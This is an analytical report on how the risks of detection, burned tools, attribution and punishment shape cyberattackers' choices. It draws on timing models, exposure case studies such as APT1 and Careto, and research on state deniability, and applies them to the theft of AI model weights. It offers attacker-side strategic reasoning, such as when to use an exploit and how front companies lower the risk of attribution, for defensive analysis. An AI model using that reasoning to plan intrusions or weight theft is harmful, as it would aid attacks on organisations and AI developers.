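# How fear of being caught shapes cyberattackers, and what it means for defence and for the theft of AI model weights

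## What an attacker loses by being caught

A cyberattack is an intrusion into someone else's computer systems to copy, alter or destroy data, or to stop the systems working. States carry out cyberattacks through intelligence services, armed forces and contractors, mostly to spy and sometimes to sabotage. Criminals do it for money, through theft, fraud or extortion. Hacktivists do it for a political cause and usually want publicity.

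Security writers often claim that states protect their secrecy, their tools and their ability to deny involvement, while criminals and hacktivists accept exposure. This claim needs testing. A defender who believes it will draw practical conclusions, for instance that an alarm which frightens off a spy is wasted on an extortionist. Even planning documents that come close to making this contrast do not draw it cleanly. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a white paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart for the US research organisation MITRE, sorts adversaries into five levels. Political activists, at level two, do not care about detection, while professional intelligence services, at level four, care a great deal. But organised crime shares level three with some government bodies, and attackers at that level do worry about detection. Nation-state militaries, at level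 five, worry less than those at level four, and mind exposing their methods only where exposure would stop them from finishing the job.

*Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, has a nearly identical scale but leaves out the types of actor. NIST offers the scale as a starting point for organisations to adapt, so it records how planners picture attackers and isn't evidence about the attackers themselves.

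The question now also applies to the theft of model weights from AI companies. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. A thief would want them because they provide a trained model without the data, research and computing needed to train one. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to the research organisation RAND (2024).

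### Four events under one name

"Being caught" covers four different events. Detection happens when the defender notices an intrusion, either during it or afterwards. Burning means losing a tool, an access route or an agent because its use revealed it to defenders. Attribution links the intrusion to a person, group or government. Punishment is the harm that somebody then imposes in response, such as prison, sanctions or retaliation.

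An attacker can be detected long before it loses its tools or is identified, as an invented case shows. A team working for a government breaks into a foreign drug company through a flaw in its remote-access software that nobody else knows about, and copies research files for three weeks. The intrusion is detected when an administrator notices that a server sent out far more data overnight than it should have. But the company keeps its logs for only a few days, and the administrator never finds the way in. The flaw is not burned, and the team goes on using it against other companies. Half a year later, an engineer at the software's maker finds the flaw while investigating odd crash reports from another victim, and ships a patch. The team can no longer use the flaw against anyone, but still nobody knows who the team is. Another year passes before an intelligence agency links the servers that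 received the stolen data to two men, and its government publishes their names. The men keep working, because they live in a safe haven, a country whose authorities will neither arrest nor extradite them.

An attacker who escapes one step tends to escape the later ones. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, notes that an intrusion leaving no clues will rarely prompt an investigation, and that nobody can punish a culprit who hasn't been identified. But the steps can happen out of order. Lin describes sensors that a government plants in advance in networks an adversary might use. Such sensors reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. An agency with a sensor in the right place could identify the drug company's intruder before the company noticed anything, and could keep the name to itself.

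An arrest can come years after an intrusion. The US Justice Department charges Xu Zewei, a Chinese national whom it calls a contract hacker for China's Ministry of State Security, with intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021. Italian authorities arrested him on 3 July 2025, four years after the end of that period, and he appeared in court in Houston in April 2026. Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026) reports that Xu denies the allegations and that his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large when Italy handed Xu over. Public attribution has therefore led to Xu's detention and presumably keeps Zhang from travelling abroad. The indictment names only these two people, although the FBI counts more than 12,700 US organisations among the victims of the wider campaign. The think tank FDD (2026) says Chinese hackers rarely come before a US court,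 so for most people in Xu's line of work, attribution probably does not lead to arrest.

### How much is at stake, and how much of a gamble

Attribution sensitivity is how much an attacker loses if someone traces the operation to it. Risk tolerance is how high a chance of a given loss the attacker accepts for a given gain. People confuse the two because low attribution sensitivity and high risk tolerance can both make an attacker act boldly.

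The idea that attackers differ in their attitude to risk is old. Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, described adversaries by their resources, access and risk tolerance. Schneier (2015), in *Secrets and Lies*, lists risk as a separate attribute from objectives, access, resources and expertise. His examples show how easy it is to confuse risk tolerance with the size of a loss. He writes that terrorists are often happy to die for their cause, while criminals will risk jail. But someone who thinks dying for the cause is no great loss is hardly tolerating a risk, because in his own view he has little at stake.

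How much an attacker loses by being caught also depends on motive. Intel (2015), a paper on what drives attackers, describes a profit-seeking "Mobster" who takes whatever converts easily to cash, no matter how easily the theft can be discovered. Attackers who seek notoriety ignore targets that would bring them no attention. For them, detection is part of the reward. But the same attackers may dread a prosecutor reading out their real name, so a claim about how much an attacker minds "exposure" makes little sense unless it specifies which of the four events is meant.

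RAND's work on model weights combines attackers' ability and willingness in one score. RAND ranks attacking operations by resources and capabilities on a five-step scale of operational capacity, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of leading states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale. For each step, the 2024 study also scores the feasibility of 38 ways of getting at the weights, based on whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risk. This is reasonable for estimating the chance of a successful attack, but a defender who sees a low score cannot tell whether such attackers are unable or merely unwilling. The difference matters because unwilling attackers may become willing when the prize grows.

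### The threshold for trying

A little arithmetic keeps the size of the loss apart from the attitude to risk. Let V be the value of the prize to the attacker, L the loss if caught, and S the chance of finishing uncaught. Suppose the attempt ends in one of two ways: the attacker gets V, or gets nothing and loses L. The average result is then

S × V − (1 − S) × L.

An attacker indifferent to risk looks only at this average and tries when it is above zero. Rearranged, and ignoring operating costs, that means trying when

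S > L / (V + L).

The rule depends only on the ratio of L to V, so it can be used without assigning a monetary value to state secrets. The last column of the table below gives the thresholds for a risk-averse attacker, using a simple model that counts every loss at twice its size.

| Loss if caught | Chance of success needed, indifferent to risk | Chance of success needed, losses count double |
|---|---|---|
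| L = 0.1V | about 9% | about 17% |
| L = V | 50% | about 67% |
| L = 9V | 90% | about 95% |

A risk-averse attacker minds a loss more than it welcomes an equal gain, so it behaves as if L were larger, which raises every threshold. A taste for risk lowers them.

Suppose an attacker with L = 0.1V has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts bring, on average, one prize and nine small losses, which leaves the attacker 0.1V ahead, so it isn't reckless even though it fails nine times out of ten. A group with L = V that attacks at a 20% chance of success is gambling. It loses 0.6V per attempt on average, and it is treating the loss as if it were a quarter of its true size. A defender who sees only a stream of long-shot attacks can't tell the two apart, but they respond differently to threats. Raising the careful attacker's loss from 0.1V to V raises its threshold, the lowest chance of success it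 will accept, from 9% to 50%. A threat deters the gambler less, because it has already shown that it discounts what it stands to lose.

The rule also implies that attackers who would lose little by failing can sensibly try even when they expect to fail. The advice in NIST's guide, not to expect an attack from adversaries who do not expect to achieve their objectives, therefore holds only for attackers with much to lose.

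Among other simplifications, the formula treats L as a single number, although the four events bring different losses and have different odds. One way to calculate it is to multiply the loss from each event by its probability once the defender has noticed something, then add the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker is certain to lose a tool worth 0.2V, has a 50% chance of an attribution that would mean a loss of V, and has a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to a loss of 20V. These add 0.2V, 0.5V and 0.2V, so L is 0.9V and the threshold is about 47%. The punishment adds no more to L than the lost tool does, because it is so unlikely.

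The formula also assumes that a caught attacker gains nothing. But someone who steals data may already have the copy by the time an alarm goes off, and the victim cannot take it back. If the attacker keeps V in either case, it tries whenever V exceeds (1 − S) × L, which is a weaker condition. If L is no more than V, any chance of escaping notice is enough. If L = 9V, the attacker still needs a chance of about 89%, down from 90%. Late detection therefore does very little to deter a data thief with a modest amount to lose, but deters one with a great deal to lose almost as well as early detection would.

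S is the attacker's own estimate. Lin argues that no adversary can be fully confident of hiding its identity from the victim, and that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because of that doubt.

### Who bears the loss

So far this report has treated the attacker as one party with one L. In practice, the person carrying out the attack, the unit that employs him, the state that sponsors the unit and any insider who helped them get in stand to lose different things.

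Who faces consequences depends largely on whom the defender identifies. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who launched the intrusion, and to the adversary ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the hacked machine of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The machine is controlled by a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer, who had mentioned a problem with the facility that was attacked. A police force could be content with identifying the man in Greece, but a foreign ministry would want to know about the boss's contact with Russian intelligence.

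The consequences for the sponsoring state also depend on the kind of attribution. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, separate technical attribution (where the operation came from and how it worked) from political attribution (a public declaration of who was responsible) and legal attribution (imputing the act to a state under international law). A public accusation can embarrass a government, but it does not by itself entitle the victim to take countermeasures, which require a wrongful act legally attributable to that state. A state can also be legally responsible for acts it never ordered. In Chen and colleagues' example, a military cyber officer uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without authorisation, and the act is still attributed to the state. A break-in that an official carries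 out purely for private gain is not attributed to the state.

A government and the people who hack for it can therefore have different interests. A hacking unit might earn credit for whatever it brings back and leave the diplomatic consequences to others. Its L might be 0.1V, while the government above it would lose 9V. At a 60% chance of success, the unit would want to attack, but the government would refuse if consulted. A contractor, by contrast, can have more to lose than the government. Xu could spend decades in prison if a court convicts him on all counts, while the ministry that allegedly directed him is not on trial. A defender who considers only what "China" or "Russia" fears will miss the fears of the people doing the work, and may also wrongly assume that a ministry controls the risks a unit is taking on its own.

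Recruited insiders are perhaps in the worst position. RAND includes bribery and extortion among the ways to reach model weights, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. When an insider is exposed, the recruiter loses an agent, while the insider goes to prison. In a case published by the US Justice Department (2026), which involved no hacking, a political operative was sentenced to 48 months for acting as a covert agent of China. A recruiter therefore has to change the insider's calculation. A bribe raises V. Extortion threatens the insider with harm for refusing, so even one with nothing to gain will cooperate if that harm exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of it. The recruiter can also lie about the odds, because the insider's choice depends on what the insider believes S to be.

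## Losing tools and access by using them

Even a government that ignores every accusation and keeps its hackers at home loses a way into systems when a software maker patches the flaw it relied on. The most prized tools are zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Each use gives defenders a chance to notice the exploit and fix the flaw. Holding an exploit in reserve is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw first.

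### Use it now or keep it

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, a paper of 2014, turned this dilemma into a small model. Somebody holds a "resource", meaning whatever gets them into a particular target's computers: one or more zero-day exploits, perhaps with an insider or a confidence trick as well. Each year the holder learns what is at stake and decides whether to use the resource now or keep it. The model has five quantities:

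- S is stealth, the chance that the tool still works next year if the holder uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it still works next year if the holder leaves it alone.
- s is the stakes, or what using the tool would bring this year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely various stakes are in future years, but not when the big ones will come.
- w is the discount rate. At w = 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today.
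- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the holder will use the tool. It is the only one of the five that the holder chooses.

Here S means stealth, not the chance of finishing uncaught, and V means the value of holding the tool, not the value of the prize.

If the stakes reach T, the holder collects them and has a chance S of still owning a working tool next year. G(T) is the average of the stakes in the years that reach T. If the stakes fall short, the holder collects nothing and has a chance P of still owning the tool. So

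V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

V appears on both sides because a tool that survives is worth as much next year as it is now. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so that each year the stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal chance. Take w = 0.9, persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.1, which means that a tool rarely survives being used. A holder with a threshold of 3 acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average when acting. The top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 2/3 × 0.63 = 0.70, and V comes to 4.29. These are the values for the other thresholds and for two higher levels of stealth:

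| Threshold T | Stealth 0.1 | Stealth 0.5 | Stealth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 3.85 | 6.36 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 6.60 | 11.90 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 6.52 | 10.71 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 6.02 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 3.74 | 4.95 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 3.08 | 3.57 |

At stealth 0.1, the holder does best by waiting until the stakes are 3 or more. At stealth 0.8, the tool is as likely to survive being used as being stored, so the holder should use it at once, whatever the stakes. Higher persistence favours waiting. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, the holder of a tool with persistence 0.1 should use it immediately, while the holder of one with persistence 1.0 should wait until the stakes reach 4.

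The equation also implies that using the tool is worthwhile whenever today's stakes exceed the future value the holder expects to lose by using it. Use lowers the tool's chance of lasting the year from P to S, so the expected loss is w × (P − S) × V. In the worked example, the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or about 2.7, so use is worthwhile only on a roll of 3 or higher.

### Steady stakes and rare ones

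Suppose a thief who sells stolen card numbers has the same tool, with persistence 0.8 and stealth 0.1. Cards bring in about the same every year, so the thief's stakes are constant, say at 3.5, the average roll of the die. The thief should use the tool immediately and keep using it until it stops working. No better year is coming, so waiting only delays the gain and risks losing the tool before it is used. This holds for any stealth and persistence, as long as a gain today is worth more than the same gain next year.

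A state may face a very different spread of stakes. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs the most important events matter far more than typical ones, so they change the die's payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same tool and discount rate, the equation then gives a threshold of 16. The state uses the tool only on a roll of 5 or 6, which comes up on average one year in three. It passes up a payoff of 8, even though it has a one in five chance each year of losing the tool if it doesn't use it.

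A thief who breaks in at the first opportunity and a state that holds a working exploit for years are both indifferent to risk, and both are trying to get the most value from the same tool. They behave differently only because the state is more likely to get a better occasion to use it. An observer might well mistake this difference for recklessness in the thief and timidity in the state.

An attacker's stakes depend on the job, not necessarily on whether the attacker is a state or a criminal. A ministry that wants a steady supply of foreign companies' documents has stakes much like the card thief's, while a gang that hopes for one enormous ransom has stakes more like those of a state preparing for a war. The same organisation may also do several kinds of job.

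### Three attacks and an objection

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that entered the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. They infer that Stuxnet had low persistence because it used four zero-day exploits. A tool that needs four flaws, each with a 90% chance of lasting the year, has only about a 66% chance of lasting the year. Its designers took great care over stealth. The worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, and it kept the control panel from showing the change. Nobody detected it for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's enrichment was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favour immediate use, which is apparently what happened.

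The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, fits their model less well. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. In the model, such low stealth is a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev explain the haste by the stakes. Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet, and mistakes in the attacking program suggest a rushed job. That is plausible, but an attacker who wants to send a message also wants the victim to notice, and in the model being noticed only hurts the attacker.

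Chinese attackers used their tools for routine espionage even though defenders often discovered it and the stakes on an ordinary day were modest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the tools had a short shelf life, or that they were stealthy enough against careless targets. Mandiant, a US security company, found that one Chinese group kept its access to a victim's network for 1,764 days, which supports the second explanation. The same group broke into at least 17 new victims in January 2011. At that volume the stakes are probably close to constant, which would be reason enough to use the tools at once.

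These cases are a weak test of the model, because Axelrod and Iliev know what each attacker did and choose stakes and persistence that make that choice sensible. Their fourth case, which involves no hacking, doesn't fit the model. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals to pressure Japan into releasing a detained ship's captain. China got him back within days, but other countries then invested in their own supply, so it could not use the same threat again. Under the model, China should have waited for a bigger dispute, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it acted too early. If they treat every mismatch as the attacker's mistake, no case can count against the model.

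Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the model's main quantities are hard to measure. They accept that past cases provide enough information to estimate stealth and persistence. But they consider the stakes too poorly defined to be useful, since politicians in a heated dispute treat every situation as high-stakes, and they say the threshold can't be measured. They also want an explicit term for what the attacker loses on discovery, such as the harm to US-German relations after Germany learned that Angela Merkel's phone had been bugged.

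Their concession about stealth and persistence is fair. One study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, an attack has about a 31% chance of surviving a year of use. The study could not count attacks that nobody ever found, so the true figure may be higher. Outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the known flaws in two web browsers over three years, which implies a persistence, P, of about 0.98. With those two numbers, the holder in the die game should wait for a 4.

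Paulson and Griffin replace the stakes and the threshold with a gain and a loss that can change over time. These quantities are hardly easier to measure, and the two propose estimating them by ranking outcomes or pooling decision makers' guesses. Their results also depend heavily on how the gain changes. For everyday Chinese espionage, immediate use is best at every level of persistence if the gain is constant, but almost never best if the gain moves randomly up or down by a small step each period. In the random version, they also choose the best date for each simulated run in hindsight, which no attacker could do.

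Their objection is a good one against anyone who wants to calculate a date for an attack, and it applies to their own model too. It weakens the comparison between the card thief and the state less, because we only need to know that the thief's stakes don't vary to conclude that the thief should not wait.

Paulson and Griffin set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8 for Stuxnet, which taken literally means that using the worm made it four times as likely to survive. This assumption can still make sense for access, if not for the exploit used to gain it, because a patch that closes the way in does not necessarily remove an intruder already inside. An attacker who expects a flaw to disappear soon may therefore break in early to preserve access, then wait before using it.

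### What groups did after exposure

Few people outside an attacking organisation know how it weighs its decisions, but researchers can observe how it reacts when they publish its methods. They report that a group may stop operating for good, pause and return later, or retool by replacing the malware, servers and domain names that defenders have learned to recognise. Groups often both pause and retool, and outsiders find it hard to tell a group that has retooled very well from one that has stopped.

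In February 2013 Mandiant published a report linking a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's label for a skilled intruder that keeps coming back.) The report came with more than 3,000 technical details that defenders could use to recognise the group. Essner (2014), of Mandiant, gives a timeline in *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*. On Monday 18 February the group worked as usual, and Mandiant released the report at ten that evening, US Eastern time. On Tuesday the group took its domains out of use, changed their registration records, removed its tools from victims' machines and cleared the folders it had worked in. To keep its access to those victims, it also installed new backdoors, which are programs that let an intruder return at will.

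APT1 did slow down, though. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reports Mandiant's finding that APT1 resumed normal operations within 160 days. APT12, a Chinese group that reportedly broke into the *New York Times*, took 150 days after its own exposure in January 2013. Mandiant measured this by counting the groups' connections to their control servers and comparing the counts with those from the three previous years. The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014) recounts that Mandiant had treated publication as a chance to see whether exposure could lead to a diplomatic solution, and concluded that so far it had not. But five months of reduced activity is a substantial loss for a group that steals continuously.

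The 160 days may also overstate the pause. Mandiant could only count connections it recognised, and a group that has just changed its servers and malware is harder to recognise. Mandiant knew before publishing that it might lose much of its ability to follow the group, and decided that the benefits outweighed that risk.

It is hard to say whether APT1 paused because it had lost its tools or because Mandiant had named it. The behaviour of other Chinese groups should help, since the report did not expose their tools. If they also paused, someone above them probably ordered it. But Mandiant gave conflicting accounts of how they reacted. Essner reports that all the suspected Chinese groups reacted in coordination, and takes this as a sign of central control. CRN's *Mandiant* quotes the company's McWhorter, who wrote that the other groups "were not directly affected". Essner's slides also record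 that groups changed only the parts of their methods that had become public, which suggests they retooled because they had lost tools, whatever the reason for the pause.

After the *New York Times* described the break-in, APT12 went quiet, and around May 2013 it deployed new versions of two malware families that had not changed since 2011. The security company FireEye compared such a change to turning a battleship, because a large group has to rewrite its malware, move its infrastructure and perhaps retrain its staff (*New York Times malware back with a new twist*, Vigilance Security Magazine, 2013). FireEye could not say for sure that the publicity caused the change.

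A second exposure is evidence against the battleship comparison. In June 2014 another company, Arbor Networks, described one of APT12's backdoors in detail. By late August the group was attacking Taiwanese government organisations with a modified version, according to FireEye's account in Australian Security Magazine, *Darwin's Favorite APT Group*. The changes included how the program identified itself to its control server and the format of the web addresses it requested, and they were enough to get past the existing detection rules. The group still got in through a Microsoft Word flaw with a 2012 catalogue number. At least in these attacks, it relied on victims who had not installed patches rather than on zero-day exploits, and Arbor's article did not change that.

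The group known as Careto, or the Mask, reacted far more drastically, shutting everything down within about four hours after the Russian security company Kaspersky published a short preview of its findings. The operators, who appear to be Spanish speakers, had spied on governments, embassies and energy companies since 2007, using at least one zero-day exploit. Kaspersky's *The Mask* (2014) recounts that the company might never have found them if they had not tried to exploit an old flaw in its software. Costin Raiu, who led the research, warned that they could come back quickly if they wanted to.

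For ten years Kaspersky found no further trace of Careto, and anyone counting cases in 2018 would have recorded it as a group that stopped. Then Kaspersky's *Careto is back* attributed attacks in 2019, 2022 and early 2024 to the group, with medium to high confidence. One organisation in Latin America had been a victim before 2014 and was again in 2019 and 2022. The malware was new, but some file names followed the old pattern. Kucherin and Rivero López (2024) write in *The Mask has been unmasked again* that the group had been doing its best over that decade to avoid getting caught. Careto did not stop for good, but it may have paused for five years, or it may have retooled within months and escaped notice.

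Careto and APT12 were both probably working for states, and both had their methods published in 2014. Careto shut down within hours and disappeared from view, while APT12 edited its backdoor and carried on. The model provides one explanation, since Careto's elaborate malware must have cost far more to replace. But Kaspersky had not named a country, so Careto's sponsor also still had its anonymity to protect. We therefore can't tell how much the shutdown was due to the political risk of being named and how much to the expense of losing tools.

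### When tools become cheaper and shorter-lived

In Axelrod and Iliev's equation a lost tool is gone for good, but a replacement cost is easy to add. Suppose the holder can buy an equally good tool at any time for a price C. Losing the tool then costs C, provided C is less than the tool's value V. Otherwise it isn't worth replacing. The cost of using the tool becomes w × (P − S) × C, which is 0.63 × C in the die example with stealth 0.1. If a replacement costs 3, the holder should act on a roll of 2 or more. If it costs 1, the holder should act on every roll, even though it will probably lose the tool each time.

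Axelrod and Iliev reported that the most valuable zero-day exploits could sell for over $100,000, and that the US government was the biggest buyer. They also noted that the supply was large. Researchers had found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012, and new versions kept adding more. These figures are too old to show what an exploit costs or how long it lasts today. But the model can still be used to distinguish how three changes that people tend to group together as "better security" affect the threshold.

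When everyone finds flaws faster, persistence falls. If stealth is half of persistence, lowering persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the tool's value from 5.77 to 3.85 and its threshold from 3 to 1. The owner then uses the tool at the first opportunity, even against targets that were not worth the risk before. Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing exploit market to have this effect, because a flaw that more people are looking for is less likely to stay secret.

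Faster detection and patching after an attack lower stealth instead. In the table, a drop in stealth from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the tool's value from 12.50 to 4.29 and raises the threshold from 1 to 3, so the owner becomes choosier about when to use it. Defenders can help lower stealth by sharing what they learn about an intrusion, because a tool caught at one victim then becomes less stealthy against all of them. Publishing a patch is not enough on its own, since a study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30% of released vulnerabilities were still unpatched after a month.

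Cheaper replacement lowers the threshold and weakens the effect of better detection. Even if every use means losing the tool, the cost of using it cannot exceed w × P × C. With a replacement cost of 1, that limit is 0.72 in the die example, which is below the lowest possible roll. So if losing tools is the only concern, an owner of tools this cheap attacks whatever the chance of detection. Criminals who rent their malware already seem close to this position. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), when disruptions hit Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, its rival Vidar took its place.

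If finding new flaws gets easier for both attackers and defenders, persistence and replacement cost should both fall, encouraging attackers to use their tools earlier and more often. Quicker patching after an attack encourages them to hold back, but mostly with tools that are still expensive. Many attackers have both cheap and expensive tools. Essner describes intruders who replaced all their tools and infrastructure within two days, and who revealed their best capabilities only as a last resort. A company that has seen only cheap and noisy intrusions therefore can't conclude that the same people have nothing better. They may be saving their better tools until the company, or an AI developer with more valuable model weights, has something worth losing those tools for.

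## Why states hide their hand, and when they stop caring

Careto's operators shut down within hours of Kaspersky's preview, even though Kaspersky never named the government behind them. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group that broke into several of the largest US phone companies, has kept operating even though the US government publicly named it and sanctioned a company that supports it. Both groups probably work for states, so the common claim that states guard their deniability fits Careto much better than Salt Typhoon.

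### From secrecy to admission

A sponsor has two things to hide, the operation itself and its own role in it. US military and intelligence agencies distinguish between the two, as the political scientists Poznansky and Perkoski explained in a 2016 article for War on the Rocks. Clandestine operations conceal the planning and execution, covert operations conceal the sponsor, and an operation can be one without being the other. A spy who copies files wants the theft to go unnoticed, and as long as it does, nobody asks who ordered it. A saboteur who stops a factory can't keep the stoppage secret and can only hide who caused it.

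Once the victim knows about an operation, the sponsor can still deny responsibility, though people may not believe the denial. The idea of plausible deniability goes back to a 1948 directive of the US National Security Council, which defined covert action as operations planned so that outsiders would not see the government's responsibility, and so that the government could plausibly disclaim it if they uncovered the operation. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that such deniability barely existed even during the Cold War. Many operations that count as successful were "apparent but not acknowledged", meaning the target knew who was responsible but the sponsor never admitted it. As archives in the former Soviet bloc opened, historians learned that Soviet intelligence had known about many supposedly secret Western operations.

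A denial can also lose its plausibility over time. In 2016 somebody using the name Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a Romanian, claimed to have hacked the US Democratic Party and released its documents. Russia denied involvement. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, thought Guccifer's nationality was far from settled. Two years later Cormac and Aldrich listed Russia's denial among those that were unconvincing. They complain that most definitions of plausible deniability leave out how long a denial must stay plausible, which makes it hard to say whether a denial like this one worked. Russia may only have needed people to be unsure until the election was over.

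A sponsor can also neither confirm nor deny its involvement. According to Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, states accused of cyber operations typically do this, either by declining to comment or by issuing a "non-denial denial", which sounds like a denial but doesn't contain one. Brown and Fazal argue that this ambiguity is useful because it avoids the provocation of an open admission and leaves rivals believing that the state may have the skill and resolve to carry out such attacks.

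Whether silence can build such a reputation depends on who else stays silent. Silence leaves rivals suspicious but unsure only when guilty states stay silent more often than innocent ones, and innocent ones sometimes stay silent too. If innocent states always denied accusations, silence would amount to a confession. If a government met every accusation with silence, rivals would learn nothing from its silence about a particular attack. A refusal to comment may also just be an intelligence service's habit.

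Finally, attackers can admit what they did, either publicly or only to the victim. Poznansky and Perkoski's later study, *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace*, examines this choice. According to UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, they found that it depends on the goals of the attack and on whether the attacker is a state or a non-state group. The goals matter because a spy gains nothing by owning up, while an attacker who wants the victim to change a policy has to let the victim know who wants the change. A state can do that in private, which leaves both governments free to say nothing in public.

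### The argument from cost

The usual reason to expect restraint from states is that being identified has consequences, such as sanctions, retaliation or damaged relations. Leaders foresee these consequences, so they hide their state's part in operations and avoid operations when they can't hide it well enough.

How much being identified harms a state depends on how other governments respond. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets point out that publishing information has a political effect only when people collectively recognise that something has come to light and turn it into a political issue. Governments often prefer not to start that process. Kuehn (2023), writing for the think tank ORF America, describes public attribution as a political tool that states use or withhold for geopolitical reasons. The victim may also have to reveal how it identified the attacker,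 which could draw attention to unpatched flaws or expose its detection methods.

Being identified can even help the sponsor. Cormac and Aldrich recount that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, because it made him look like a man of action. In Indonesia, where the CIA ran extensive covert operations during the Cold War, a senior CIA official said the purpose was to hold President Sukarno's "feet to the fire", which could hardly have worked unless Sukarno knew who was applying the pressure. These examples don't show that the gains from exposure are usually larger than the losses, since Kennedy's popularity at home doesn't measure the harm the invasion did to the United States abroad.

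The claim that leaders foresee the consequences assumes that the people who would suffer them also make the decisions, but a hacking unit may be taking the risks on its own. Leaders sometimes deliberately avoid knowing about an operation so that they can deny it, but then they can't weigh its risks. Cormac and Aldrich explain that some scholars think deniability mainly works at home, where it lets senior officials say they knew nothing and blame "rogue elephants" lower down.

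To foresee the consequences of an attack, leaders would also have to predict how the victim will respond, and researchers disagree about that. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reviews the evidence. Leal and Musgrave found that Americans are more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. But Abramson and Baram found that governments look for face-saving ways to calm things down after cyberattacks, even when they are highly confident about who was responsible. An attacker that judges by American public opinion may therefore overestimate how strongly the president will respond.

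Even leaders who foresee the consequences correctly may not hold back if they can hide, because hiding makes restraint less necessary. The attacker in the invented example from the start of this report had an L of 0.9V: 0.2V for a lost tool, 0.5V for attribution and 0.2V for punishment. Suppose it now works through a front company that cuts the chances of attribution and punishment to a fifth. L falls to 0.34V, and the chance of success it needs to justify attacking falls from 47% to 25%. A state that puts a lot of effort into hiding may therefore attack more often than one that can't hide.

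States may also deny operations for reasons other than avoiding blame. A denial that nobody believes can still limit escalation, because the victim's leaders don't have to answer a public boast and can more easily ignore domestic demands for retaliation. Duffield (2024) argues in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* that governments use covert action to influence stories about security threats that matter to the audiences who keep them in power. If so, a government may want some of those audiences to see through its denial.

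### Testing whether denial limits retaliation

Sukin and Hedgecock tested how denial affects the response to an attack with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an attack in a coastal city in Somalia where US forces train local troops. The casualties were four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a military response, an economic response or no response, and in most cases they also chose a target.

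The more deniable the attack, the more likely the cadets were to escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation as crossing a major threshold that the attack had not crossed, such as answering a cyberattack with armed force or answering an attack by insurgents by striking the state behind them. But the responses to deniable attacks were also less intense overall. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with a ladder of ten rungs. A state might answer an attack on rung 2 with one on rung 4, because the stakes are still low, and an attack on rung 8 with one on rung 7, because going higher is dangerous. Only the first response is an escalation, but it is still the milder of the two.

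How hard the victim retaliates matters more to an attacker than whether the response counts as escalation. The experiment therefore supports the idea that denial can benefit an attacker even when nobody believes it. In two of the three versions of the attacker, cadets read that Iran was involved, so the researchers could study deniability separately from uncertainty about who was responsible.

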